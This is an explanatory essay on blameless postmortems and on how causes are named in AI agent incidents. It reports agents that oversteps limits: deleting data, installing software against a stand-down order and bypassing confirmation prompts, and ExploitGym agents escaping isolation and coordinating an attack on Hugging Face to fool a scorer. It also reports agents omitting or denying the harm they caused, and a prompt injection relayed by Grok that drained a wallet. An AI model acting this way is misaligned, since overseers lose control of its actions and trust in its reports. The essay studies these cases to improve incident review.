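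The book's model document, Google's *Example Postmortem*, describes an invented outage. News of a newly discovered Shakespeare sonnet sends a crowd of users to a Shakespeare search engine, which then fails for 66 minutes. The sonnet contains a word the engine has never indexed, and every failed search leaks a little of a limited resource. The document lists the combination of exceptional load and this leak under "root causes", and lists the sudden traffic separately as the trigger. It also has nine action items, each with an owner and a type such as "prevent" or "mitigate", and a section on near misses called "where we got lucky".

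The timeline shows how blamelessness works in practice. It includes names for most steps in the response, but the 15:34 entry records an order-of-magnitude calculation error without a name. Readers learn that the error happened and when, which is all they need to prevent another.

In Surfing Complexity's *OOPS writeups*, Lorin Hochstein, a former Netflix engineer, shares an outline that has sections for "contributors/enablers" and "mitigators" but no field for a root cause. He gives every write-up the same title, "How we got here".

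The evidence that blameless postmortems improve safety comes mostly from experience. Allspaw reports that engineers who feel safe become keen to help others avoid their mistakes, and Google credits its postmortem culture with fewer outages, but neither gives figures. Calling a review blameless achieves little by itself. An article in ACM Queue describes review meetings where people may blame each other anyway, or where someone has the job of reminding everyone that they are blameless.

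### Cook's argument against root causes

Hochstein's missing field reflects an argument by the physician Richard Cook. In *How Complex Systems Fail*, Cook argues that hospitals, power stations and transport networks have many layers of defence, so a single fault rarely causes a catastrophe. Several small faults have to combine, each necessary but not sufficient alone. He concludes that naming a "root cause" is "fundamentally wrong" and comes from a social need to blame something specific. Allspaw applied the argument to web services in *Each necessary, but only jointly sufficient*, where he compares finding the root cause of a failure to finding the root cause of a success.

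Causes that were all necessary rank equally under a but-for test, but a reviewer can still rank them for a stated purpose. Cook's premise also fits some agents badly. He describes systems that are "heavily and successfully defended", whereas Ash decided to remove members from the Discord server and did so with no safeguard in place. When an agent has unrestricted tools and no approval step, there may be only two or three contributing factors, and a reviewer shouldn't add more to make the system look complex.

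He also warns that repairs aimed at the last action before an accident do little, because the same combination of faults seldom recurs, and each repair makes the system more complicated. Google's engineers have since moved in a similar direction. *Site Reliability Engineering, 2nd Edition* (Beyer, Jones and colleagues, 2026) has a chapter on major outages in which no single component fails, and *The Case of the Misnamed Cities* (Barroso, 2026) compares root cause analysis with CAST on a Google Maps incident.

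### Who still needs protection?

The people who work with an agent have as much to fear from a review as Etsy's engineers did. An agent's log may record every command, but it seldom shows why an engineer granted such broad access or whether the person who approved an action had read the request. *Why 'Fix the Prompt' Is a Root Cause Fallacy* (2026), a practitioner's article on tianpan.co, therefore keeps the principle that engineers who fear blame hide information. It changes only the technical method, to allow for agents that behave differently from run to run.

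In the constitution incident, the published chat logs show that the owner, Chris, encouraged Ash to kick people out. A company employee who had said the same thing privately might never mention it for fear of blame, and the review would miss a possible cause. A non-owner who discovers by accident that an agent obeys strangers also needs protection from blame, since that person may be the only witness. A real attacker should not get this protection, because the assumption of good intentions is false in that case.

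A promise not to punish an AI agent doesn't make its account of a failure more candid or more accurate. The agent has no job to lose, and an angry message only changes its current context unless someone saves the message or trains the model on it. Training could still distort the agent's reports, because a model rewarded for reporting success may learn to report success whether or not it succeeded. The reviewer therefore still has to judge whether the agent's account is accurate.

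### Agents as witnesses

The best figures on whether agents report the harm they cause come from the ROGUE-AI replications, where Wang and colleagues compared the agent's final message with the state of the system. Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in 77 of its 136 harmful sessions (57%), and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 18 of 49 (37%). A company that relied on these messages to detect incidents would have missed a large share of them.

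The figures combine omissions with denials, and an agent can do either without intending to deceive. Often the agent may not have noticed the harm. When another model examined 164 harmful sessions of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, it found none in which the agent named the hazard in writing before the harmful step. Yet in 64 sessions the agent had already read a tool output that showed the hazard, and in 15 it quoted the evidence without treating it as a risk. An agent's written reasoning can therefore omit the most important fact.

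Agents can also be wrong about simpler matters. Shapira and colleagues report that Ash announced "I'm done responding" more than a dozen times but replied again whenever somebody new addressed it. In another case, an agent read its own earlier messages in a shared channel, thought a second copy of itself had written them, and began posting its source code to compare the two. Shapira and colleagues add that a false report does further damage because people and other agents base later decisions on it.

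An agent's confession needs to be checked as carefully as a denial. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a small software company. Its founder, Jer Crane, asked the agent to explain itself and received what he called a confession, which listed the safety rules it had broken. He published the story as *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. People tend to believe a confession because the person making it usually has something to lose, which an agent does not. The agent wrote the list after the deletion, when asked about it, so even if the list is correct, it does not establish that the agent considered those rules before it acted.

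The questioner can also influence the answer. After Ash published researchers' names without consent, one researcher rejected every remedy it offered, and Ash went from redacting names to deleting memories, disclosing files and promising to leave the server. An accusing question after an incident could draw out admissions in the same way. In *Do not yell at the language model*, Goedecke advises against forcing a model to admit mistakes. Replit's customer did this when he had the coding agent write an apology to the company's support staff.

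Reviewers can get most of what Allspaw asks of engineers from other sources.

| What an engineer would explain | Better evidence for an agent |
|---|---|
| What it did, and when | Command and message logs stored where the agent cannot edit them |
| What effects it observed | The tool outputs exactly as the model received them |
| What it expected | Reasoning written before the action, used only as a lead |
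| What it assumed | Replays in which one suspected assumption is corrected |
| How it understood the order of events | The full text in front of the model at the harmful step |

The last row can reverse a finding. According to Wang and colleagues, the assistant that deleted more than 200 emails had shortened its record of the conversation to save space, and in doing so lost the user's instruction to only suggest deletions. A reviewer who read the whole chat would conclude that the agent ignored the instruction, but the shortened text given to the model no longer contained it.

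Where logs are stored matters because OpenClaw agents can rewrite even their own daily notes. Discord's records would be better evidence of Ash's removals than Ash's own records. Somebody other than the agent should check the mailbox, the database or the member list to establish the harm.

Even complete logs may not show why an agent acted as it did. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) describes a shortage of tools for working out why an agent misbehaved, a shortage that several companies and research groups were trying to fix during the tests. An agent's own account can still save time by pointing the reviewer to a file or a command. The reviewer should ask an open question, record its exact wording with the answer, and check every claim in the answer.

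### Blamelessness can protect the wrong party

Allspaw and Google developed their practice within single companies, where managers could both protect an engineer and pay for the repair. Agent incidents usually involve several organisations with competing interests. Crane blamed systemic failures at two vendors for the loss of his data. In *Bad Vibes* (2026), a blogger writes about an operator whose agent could read a stored access token, and accuses the operator of trusting an unreliable system without guardrails and then shifting the blame onto others. A postmortem that records only that "safeguards were insufficient" would suit whichever party had decided against the safeguards.

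Defenders of the practice reply that "blameless" never meant free of consequences. Maric (2026), in *Incident post-mortems that change nothing*, argues that safety science paired candid analysis with clear ownership of the repairs, and that software teams kept only the language. He claims that about half of production incidents repeat problems teams had already documented and supposedly solved. Code for America's *From Accident to Investment* calls the intended approach "forward-looking accountability". Both replies help get repairs done, but they don't determine whether anyone should answer for the original choice.

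Allspaw uses the term "just culture" for an effort to balance safety and accountability. In aviation and medicine, organisations usually do not punish honest errors, but they may punish recklessness, which means knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk. The EU's 2014 regulation on reporting aviation incidents, for example, protects staff whose actions match their experience and training, but not those guilty of gross negligence or wilful violations.

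Suppose three companies each run an agent like Ash and suffer the same wrongful removals. The first company's administrator never saw OpenClaw's security advice. The second read it but believed only colleagues could reach the channel. The third had already watched a stranger manipulate the agent but still switched off the approval step to save time. The first two made honest errors, while the third was arguably reckless. The postmortem should record what each administrator knew, and somebody else should decide later whether to hold anyone accountable, so that people don't treat the interview as a trial.

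The boundary is hard to draw fairly after an accident. Cook observes that all decisions under uncertainty are gambles, and that the losing ones look like wilful disregard once the outcome is known. Shapira and colleagues recommend that builders and deployers state what human oversight exists, what it can and cannot achieve, and which failures remain possible. If a company writes this down before an incident, reviewers can judge its choices by a standard set before anyone knew the outcome.

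A company has a weaker claim to protection from blame than an engineer who fears it. Postmortems are blameless so that individuals will give testimony that only they can give. Reviewers can protect those individuals and still name the organisation that shipped a known weakness or removed a control.

### When "the model did it" replaces "human error"

Allspaw complains that investigators like to find the one place where a human touched something and call it the root cause. They can now do the same with an AI agent. The PocketOS entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), attributes the harm to the agent's "autonomous decision" but doesn't explain why one decision could destroy the backups too. Sometimes the agent wasn't even responsible for the last step. Wang and colleagues found a headline that blamed an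 AI agent for deleting a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster's own investigation blamed human error.

A postmortem can also wrongly attribute an agent's error to its instructions. In tianpan.co's *The Postmortem Template With No Row for the Model's Inference* (2026), an engineer recalls an outage in which an agent read correct recovery instructions, misjudged which situation it was in, and ran the wrong script. The template had no field for a wrong inference, so whoever wrote the postmortem recorded the instructions as incorrect. The team then planned to tighten their wording, which could not have helped.

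Google's chapter justifies blamelessness partly by saying that you can't "fix" people, only the systems around them. That reason doesn't apply to an AI agent, because engineers can replace its model, retrain it or take away a tool. Describing the agent's error in detail is therefore useful, as long as reviewers also ask what allowed the error to do damage.

A test from just culture can help decide how much the particular model mattered. Investigators ask whether a comparable person would probably have done the same thing in the same situation. With agents, engineers can replace the model with another and rerun the situation. In the ROGUE-AI replications, all five current models caused harm in 18 of the 108 cases, none did in 51, and the models split on the other 39. Switching to another of the five would probably not have removed the danger in the first 18 cases, but it might have in some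 of the 39.

The distinction between error and recklessness can also guide repairs, even though nobody would punish a model. In 22 of its 49 harmful sessions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash acted even though the hazard was visible to it, and none of the experimenters' edits, including a late warning, cut the harm by half or more. This would look reckless in a person, and it means that better warnings are unlikely to be enough for the agent and that its owner needs a different model or a block the model cannot override.

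### A postmortem for the constitution incident

A contributing-factors paragraph for Ash's removals could read as follows:

Ash removed members from the Discord server while enforcing a table of bans that Negev, a non-owner, had deliberately added to a shared rules document. The owner had opened Ash's channels to non-owners and did not require approval for removals. Ash's memory file linked to the document, which Negev could edit, and the owner received no alert when it changed. Ash refused about half of Negev's requests at first, but nobody acted on those refusals, and Negev revised the document until Ash complied. The owner had told Ash that the server was Ash's, which may have contributed if the remark came before the removals. The record does not show whether Ash would have removed the members without the table.

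The paragraph describes what Ash did and makes no claim about what Ash believed. It gives the owner's decisions without calling them careless, and it keeps Negev's intention because a reader would need it to understand the revisions. Under "where we got lucky", the review could add that Ash passed the link to another agent, Jarvis, and that the case study reports no harm from this.

The action items follow Google's format, with a column for checking that each one worked.

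| Action | Type | Owner | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold every removal until the owner approves it, using a program outside the model | Prevent | Ash's owner | A test removal waits for approval |
| Replace the link in Ash's memory with a fixed copy of approved rules | Prevent | Ash's owner | An edit to the old page changes nothing |
| Alert the owner when Ash repeatedly refuses the same person | Mitigate | Framework developer | Several refused test requests produce one alert |
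| Restore the removed members and delete the link from Jarvis's memory | Mitigate | Owners of Ash and Jarvis | The member list and Jarvis's files are correct |
| Save the model version, prompts, permissions and files whenever an incident opens | Process | Server administrator | A replay can start from the saved copy |

The alert is in the table because Ash's refusals were early warnings that could have reached its owner. On a busy server, the alert could also become a nuisance, the kind of added complication Cook warns about. The table omits telling Ash more firmly to obey only its owner because that resembles tightening the wording of instructions that were already correct. According to tianpan.co, engineers change the prompt because it is the one thing they feel they can control.

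### Reviewing a system that keeps changing

Saving a copy of the system matters more for agents than for most software, because companies update models, rewrite prompts and give agents new tools and permissions. The system may already be different by the time a team has investigated an incident and acted on the findings. Vanessa Huerta Granda, who manages resilience engineering at the lender Enova, raised this problem in the abstract of her November 2026 talk at QCon San Francisco, *It's Never the Thing That Broke*.

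Wang and colleagues' results show how quickly a finding can become outdated. A newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, caused no harm in five replications in which at least four of the earlier models had caused harm. A team that upgraded during its review might spend weeks guarding against a mistake its agent no longer makes, or wrongly assume the upgrade had solved the problem. Rerunning the whole set of replications costs between $0.54 and $47 per model, so a company could afford to repeat a test of its own incident after each update. The postmortem should date its findings and name the version they apply to.

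Gradual changes are harder to notice. In the abstract for another talk at the conference, Andrew Hatch of Cisco ThousandEyes warns that organisations under sustained pressure can drift towards failure while appearing to operate normally. A reviewer can look for drift by comparing the agent's permissions on the day of the incident with those originally approved.

In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026), Hochstein predicts that companies will let agents repair outages and that one day the agents will make a complex failure worse before any human gets involved. People would then have to understand the original fault and the failed repairs together, perhaps while the agents were still making changes. Hochstein also expects more capable agents to become harder to reason about. This weakens the core of Allspaw's method, because engineers can usually imagine why an action made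 sense to a colleague but may guess badly about an agent. Hochstein says he has "no idea" how people will treat the agents' role afterwards.

The same pressures may tempt companies to let agents write the postmortems. Google's *AI in SRE* argues that systems built with machine-written code are increasingly too complex for standard operational responses. But engineers also discover through postmortems that a system does not work as they imagined. Adrian Hornsby, a former Amazon Web Services engineer, discusses this gap in Thoughtful Technologist's *The Root Cause of Never Learning*. An agent can assemble the timeline from the logs, but the people who chose the agent's permissions should still work through it themselves, because they have to decide what the agent may do next.

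## Who named the cause in real agent incidents, and by what rule?

Most postmortems come from the organisation that had the incident, so the party naming the cause may be one of the possible causes. Four agent incidents from December 2025 to July 2026 have public accounts detailed enough to show which rule that party used to choose the cause, and which cause it would have named under a different rule.

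### An installation nobody ordered

A research laboratory at the University of Cincinnati used six AI agents in its daily work. The primary agent, built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, could run any command on its machine. An oversight agent, built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, reviewed the primary agent's work. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) describes what happened after the laboratory's principal investigator asked both agents about a new software tool.

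The primary agent recommended installing the tool immediately. The oversight agent objected that nobody had examined the tool's security or shown a clear need for it. The investigator agreed to wait. The oversight agent ordered the primary agent to stand down, and the primary agent acknowledged the order. Six hours later, the investigator forwarded a social media thread about the same tool and asked for the day's insights. The primary agent presented the tool as the solution to a configuration problem. The investigator replied "continué", meaning "keep talking". The agent answered that it would install the tool "with your approval" and ran the first command in the same turn, which left no time for an objection.

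When that command stopped at a confirmation prompt, the agent repeated it with an option that skips the prompt. This installed 107 add-ons and overwrote the registry of the agent's 17 original ones. The agent then installed a package for the whole machine and tried an administrator command, which the system refused. The investigator noticed twelve minutes into the episode and told the agent to stop. The oversight agent removed the machine-wide package the next morning but missed the add-ons and the damaged registry, which a forensic review found days later.

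Cuadros and Maiga sort the causes into three layers:

- **Enabling conditions:** unrestricted tools, no enforced policy on installing software, a stand-down order that existed only as a message, and instructions that told the agent both to ask first when uncertain and to be resourceful before asking.
- **Trigger:** the forwarded thread, combined with the ambiguous "continué".
- **Failed resolution:** the agent gave the general instruction to be resourceful more weight than the specific order not to install.

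Cuadros and Maiga decline to name a sole cause because a single case cannot separate the effects of the layers. The agent had recommended the tool before it read the thread, so the thread may have revived an old recommendation or merely preceded the installation. The permissive set-up might be enough to explain the incident, and so might models' general difficulty with conflicting instructions. The agent had run for about two weeks with the same access and no comparable incident in its logs, which hints that access alone was not enough, but two weeks is a short baseline. They say an experiment would have to vary the thread and keep the set-up constant.

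In effect, they apply a but-for test and report that they can't complete it. Two other rules can be applied. If the primary cause is the earliest controllable point, it is the laboratory's decision to give an agent unrestricted commands without a policy on installations. Wang and colleagues instead choose the cause closest to the agent's decision, which would probably be labeled "instruction disregard" here, since the agent broke a specific order.

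The agent named different causes at different times. In its first, unprompted message to the oversight agent, it blamed a missing software dependency, as if the refused administrator command were a technical fault. In a later structured debrief, it described something much closer to a policy breach. A reviewer who had relied on the first message might have supplied the missing software.

The thread's writer was addressing human developers, not trying to influence an agent, although the thread included installation commands to copy and paste. If someone had posted the same text hoping that agents would act on it, the log would look the same, but a reviewer would record a prompt injection and an attacker. A program that blocked unapproved installations would have stopped the agent in both cases. The label therefore matters for statistics and for finding the culprit, but it doesn't change the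 repair that Cuadros and Maiga recommend, which is to turn refusals into rules that software enforces.

### Candidate causes of the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. Agents in the test got out of their isolated environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. On the same day, two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They estimate that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. About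 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI attributes the behaviour to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, the models' persistence over long periods, and messages from other agents. OpenAI is claiming that these factors caused the behaviour together, and the evidence for each factor differs.

OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore over 40 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Wijk and colleagues agree that impossible tasks led agents to look for ways to cheat, and they cite a higher estimate from the creators of ExploitGym, that 30% to 40% of the tasks cannot be solved in the intended way.

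The evidence on persistence overlaps with this. Agents could become more likely to join the board as they reasoned more, and hard tasks take more reasoning, so the 93% partly reflects how long the agents kept trying. Persistence also has earlier causes. OpenAI reviewed the research model's training and found that cheating and out-of-bounds probing had increased as training went on, and that training had sometimes rewarded them.

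An unclear task probably wasn't the cause. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, pointed out that OpenAI's report left out the prompt. But according to Wijk and colleagues, the instructions clearly told agents to use only the intended vulnerability, and the agents discussed this limit at length while trying to get around it.

### A test of the shared message board

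The agents sent their messages through a software service that OpenAI had provided for another purpose. To test whether such a service matters, Wang and colleagues ran 70 agents built on Claude Haiku 4.5 in separate containers. Half lacked the decryption key they needed to finish their task, and a note said it had gone to another agent by mistake. The configuration listed a shared message board, and no rule forbade messaging. Of these 35 agents, 11 posted requests for the key, and the first request came 62 seconds after the run began.

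In the control, the same configuration line listed a read-only mirror instead. The board was still running, but none of the 70 agents posted. Those 70 include agents that had their keys, so the fair comparison is 11 of 70 against 0 of 70. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about three times in 10,000.

The impossible task also mattered, since none of the 233 agents with a key opened the board in any run. Coordination in this experiment therefore needed both an impossible task and a visible channel. This supports the idea of a confluence of causes, and it means a but-for test doesn't favour either one. A written rule was a weak defence, since 39 of 50 agents without a key still posted in a further run whose instructions forbade messaging other workers.

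The experiment reproduces only the first step of the incident and uses a different model. It cannot show whether the agents would have gone on to attack anybody, or what OpenAI's staff should have done.

### The company's own decisions

OpenAI's report lists three candidate causes but also contains evidence for a fourth. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June, security staff traced an alert to ExploitGym agents using the shared service as a message board, and the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. After the service failed in early July, OpenAI took it offline and made repairs, and tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the board or its significance at that time. It concedes that some early signals could have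 led to an earlier response and is reviewing its response procedures separately.

Singh (2026) argues in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* that describing the agents as "going rogue" treats their autonomy as the cause and hides OpenAI's responsibility for the conditions. He compares the decisions to continue with sociologist Diane Vaughan's account of the Challenger disaster, in which engineers came to accept a technical problem because they had repeatedly judged it manageable. Axios also put the missed warnings first, in the headline *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

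The confluence is harder to call "unexpected" because all three of its parts had occurred together two months before the intrusion, with less serious results. OpenAI's report describes training runs in May in which agents were accidentally given impossible tasks, kept trying, and left notes for one another.

The earliest controllable point depends on whose knowledge counts. If any team's knowledge counts as the company's, OpenAI could have acted in late May by cutting off the agents' access to the shared service, which would probably have prevented this form of coordination. If only the leaders' knowledge counts, they may have had no such opportunity before the intrusion. Under a last-clear-chance rule, the primary cause would be the decision to resume testing on 7 July, but that answer also depends on whose knowledge counts.

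OpenAI also reports that when it reran ExploitGym with the system prompt and software it uses for ChatGPT, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. The company presents this as a difference between its research tests and its products, but it is equally evidence that the lighter set-up it chose for the test was a cause of the intrusion. OpenAI switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The results are preliminary, and because the prompt and the software changed together, the comparison does not show which one made the difference.

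### What the outside investigators could examine

Wijk and colleagues agreed with OpenAI on seven questions. Six concerned the models, their instructions, and what the agents did and why. The seventh, which they added at OpenAI's request, was whether the nature of ExploitGym had contributed to the misbehaviour. They could not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, whether the safeguards were effective, or how well OpenAI had handled its own investigation. Their report could therefore confirm the impossible tasks as a cause, but it leaves open whether the company's decisions mattered.

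OpenAI also set the dates under review and could redact any non-public information. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. One redaction they note concerns how the main model was trained and used. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's premises and took no payment, although they used about $400,000 of free credits for its models. They could not run the main model themselves.

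The investigators' evidence included about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to read the transcripts. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

Even so, the outside inquiry reached a different conclusion about the agents' motive. OpenAI's report says the agents attacked Hugging Face to find solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents could already produce the required answers and mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. If the inquiry is right, hiding the solutions better would not have removed the agents' main reason for the attack.

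*After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, in The Decoder, reports what METR asked for in the days after OpenAI disclosed the incident. METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically and have independent researchers lead, or at least review in depth, the investigations of the worst ones. These researchers would trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the planned fixes address its causes. They would need to run the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. METR also suggests retraining models without certain data to see whether the behaviour changes, which would be a but-for test of the training. The August inquiry had transcripts and interviews, but did not include running the models or searching the training data.

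Access alone doesn't make an investigator independent. According to Singh, METR acknowledged that concern about future invitations had influenced its judgements during drafting and redaction, although it stands by its conclusions. The National Transportation Safety Board has less reason for such concern because its authority comes from law. By September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had promised outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, but who chooses the questions and who can remove an answer would matter just as much for a finding on causes.

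### User error or agent error at Amazon?

In December 2025, there was an interruption to Cost Explorer, a service that Amazon's cloud customers use to track their spending. According to The Decoder's summary of a Financial Times report, four people familiar with the matter said that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, carry out some changes, that Kiro had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment", and that the interruption lasted 13 hours.

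Amazon publicly replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", not AI. It said the event affected one service in one of its 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries, and it denied the newspaper's report of a second incident. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro requests authorisation by default and that the engineer had been using a role with broader permissions than expected.

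Both accounts could be true, since an engineer may have had too much access and the agent may have used that access badly. They differ on which of the two should be called the cause.

Amazon argues that the same issue could occur with any developer tool or with manual work. That argument is about whether the harm was possible without an agent. Gizmodo replied that a person could have made the same error, but did not. A but-for test, like the substitution test from just culture, depends on what would have happened if an engineer had done the job by hand. Amazon could be right that a person with those permissions could have deleted the environment, even if hardly any engineer would have chosen to.

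The evidence that could settle this is probably in Amazon's internal postmortem. Replaying the incident has not helped. In a replication by Wang and colleagues, GPT-5.6-luna never deleted the environment in 30 repeated sessions. No model reproduced the incident in a version set in cloud operations either, but the public reports left out most of the lead-up for that version.

Amazon's answer fits the earliest-controllable-point rule, because the broad permissions existed before the agent acted and the company could have narrowed them. Under Wang and colleagues' rule, the cause would probably be "unchecked authority", if the insiders are right that nobody had to approve the deletion. Amazon then introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems, which can catch mistakes by either an engineer or an agent.

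The parties also had a stake in which cause was named. Amazon sells Kiro, and its leadership had set a goal of 80% weekly use, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. Blaming an access role harms the company less than blaming its product. Some engineers, meanwhile, reportedly preferred competing tools, and people who resent a tool may be quick to blame it. If the usage goal encouraged engineers to hand over work with fewer checks, it would be an even earlier controllable point, but that is conjecture.

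### A stranger's order in another agent's post

On 4 May 2026, a payment agent called Bankrbot sent 3 billion DRB tokens, worth roughly $155,000 to $200,000, from a wallet linked to Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. According to CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*, an attacker posted a message in Morse code, Grok translated it in a public reply that tagged Bankrbot, and Bankrbot carried out the reply as a payment order. The attacker's post has since been deleted. A Bankr developer who uses the name 0xDeployer said 80% of the funds had been returned.

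All three mechanisms may be present. The attacker's text worked as a prompt injection once Grok had passed it on. Authority confusion arose when Bankrbot treated the text as an order from the wallet's controller. An identity check would have passed, because the reply came from the account that controlled the wallet, even though the attacker had written the words. Poor self-knowledge is the least certain of the three, because Grok's reply alone cannot establish whether it lacked usable information that a post from its account could move money.

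Bankr first pointed to the attack, which was both the trigger and a deliberate act by an outsider. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* quotes Bankr's team: "a prompt-injection exploit got grok to issue a transfer instruction". The team added that Bankr does not hold the wallet's keys. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, also leads with the attacker but mentions weak wallet permissions.

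0xDeployer then disclosed that an earlier version of Bankr's agent had ignored Grok's replies to stop one model's output from injecting orders into another, and that Bankr lost this block when it rewrote the agent. According to Bankless, in March 2025 a user had manipulated Grok to obtain about 4 ETH in trading fees from its wallet, and Bankr had announced that it would stop responding to Grok.

Bankr therefore knew of the danger 14 months before the transfer, controlled its own software and had already built a defence. Keeping that defence would have stopped this route, so the rewrite passes every check in the earliest-controllable-point rule. No other candidate in these four incidents passes so clearly. The attacker is also a cause and is the party most obviously at fault, but Bankr could change only its own agent. Bankr has since added a stronger block.

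Better models offer partial protection. When Wang and colleagues replicated the transfer, only an older, weaker model repeated the mistake. But a payment service cannot control which model writes the posts it reads, so it still needs its own check.

### Do parties name causes outside themselves?

None of the four parties placed the whole cause outside its own organisation. Amazon blamed an access role that its own engineer was using, OpenAI included its own models' persistence among the causes, and Bankr disclosed the lost block. But in three of the four incidents, the leading explanation did not fault what the party had most reason to defend: Amazon's product, Bankr's software and the decisions of OpenAI's staff.

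The Cincinnati paper is the exception. Cuadros and Maiga call the permissive set-up a necessary condition, even though Cuadros built and operated the system and took part in the incident. They declare this conflict of interest and rely mainly on logs for the facts. They had no product to protect, and their paper was centrally a candid account of failure.

Four cases are too few to establish a general tendency. If parties were as likely as not to give an explanation that spared them, at least three of the four would still do so 31% of the time. These incidents are also not a random sample, since disputes attract journalists and a company that plainly accepts the blame may get little coverage. A convenient explanation can also be true, and whether it is convenient depends on who counts as the party. Amazon's answer looks self-critical if the party is the whole company, but self-serving if it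 is the team that sells Kiro.

Each company changed something within its control that its main explanation had left out or played down. OpenAI's plan includes stricter isolation, wider monitoring and a centralised incident response, although its list of three causes does not include slow response. Amazon added a second reviewer, and Bankr restored its block. A reviewer should therefore look at what a company changed after an incident as well as how it explained the cause.

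| Incident | Who named a cause | Cause named | Rule implied | What another rule would name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cincinnati installation | Cuadros and Maiga | No sole cause; three layers | But-for test that one case cannot complete | Earliest controllable point: unrestricted commands without an installation policy |
| Hugging Face intrusion | OpenAI | Impossible tasks, persistence and messages from other agents | Joint causation, limited to the test and the models | Earliest controllable point: leaving the shared service in place after the warning in May |
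| Hugging Face intrusion | Wijk and colleagues | Impossible tasks, as one contributor | Contributing factors within an agreed scope | Last clear chance: resuming the tests on 7 July |
| Hugging Face intrusion | Singh | Conditions for which OpenAI was responsible | Who had the duty to set and enforce limits | Closest to the agents' decision: pursuing a goal beyond its permitted scope |
| Amazon outage | Amazon | Misconfigured access controls | Whether the harm was possible without AI | But-for test: possibly Kiro's choice to delete the environment |
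| Transfer relayed by Grok | Bankr, as quoted by BeInCrypto | Prompt injection of Grok | The trigger, a deliberate act by an outsider | Earliest controllable point: losing the block on Grok's replies in the rewrite |

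## Would another reviewer name the same cause?

Most of the parties in those four incidents had something to defend, but reviewers with nothing at stake disagree too. Researchers measure this by giving several reviewers the same material and counting how often they choose the same label. If two careful people would name different primary causes for the same incident, statistics based on those labels partly depend on who did the labelling.

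### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement is misleading when one label is much more common than the others. Suppose two reviewers each judge 100 incidents, and each marks 90 of them as having no attacker. If they had assigned those labels at random, they would still have matched on about 82 incidents (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). Cohen's kappa, the usual statistic, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

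If the two reviewers agreed on 91 incidents, κ would be (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On one common scale, values from 0.61 to 0.80 are "substantial". Under a stricter convention for a closely related statistic, values between about 0.67 and 0.80 support only tentative conclusions.

### How well accident investigators agree

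HFACS is a scheme that sorts the causes of accidents into 19 categories across four levels. In *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)*, Ergai (2013) had 125 trained people use it to sort 95 causal factors from real accident reports. Fifty-nine of them repeated the exercise two weeks later, according to the journal version by Ergai, Cohen and colleagues (2016).

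| Comparison | Four levels | 19 categories |
|---|---|---|
| Different people | 85% agreement, κ = 0.79 | 69% agreement, κ = 0.67 |
| Same person, second attempt | 90% agreement, κ = 0.87 | 78% agreement, κ = 0.77 |

With 19 categories to choose from, people contradicted their own earlier answers on more than a fifth of the factors. Much of the disagreement between people may therefore be inconsistency rather than a difference of opinion. For one of the especially divisive factors, people chose 12 of the 19 categories, and the most popular got only 35% of the votes.

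These were favourable conditions, because somebody had already extracted each factor from its report. The participants had to classify causes but not find them. (Scott Shappell, who helped develop HFACS, was also on Ergai's dissertation committee.)

In *Evaluation of a Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, O'Connor and Walker (2011) set a task closer to a real review. They divided 204 student aviation safety officers into 30 groups and gave each group the evidence from one of two military accidents. The groups used the US Defense Department's version of HFACS, which adds almost 150 detailed codes. They mostly agreed on what had not caused the accident, but not on what had. Only 14.6% of the codes that groups selected as causes reached an average agreement of 50% or more, compared with 91.0% of the codes they left unselected.

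Any form with many boxes can show high agreement between reviewers who name different causes. If a form lists 40 possible causes and two reviewers each tick two, with none in common, they still agree on the 36 boxes they both left blank. That is 90% agreement, but kappa would be slightly below zero.

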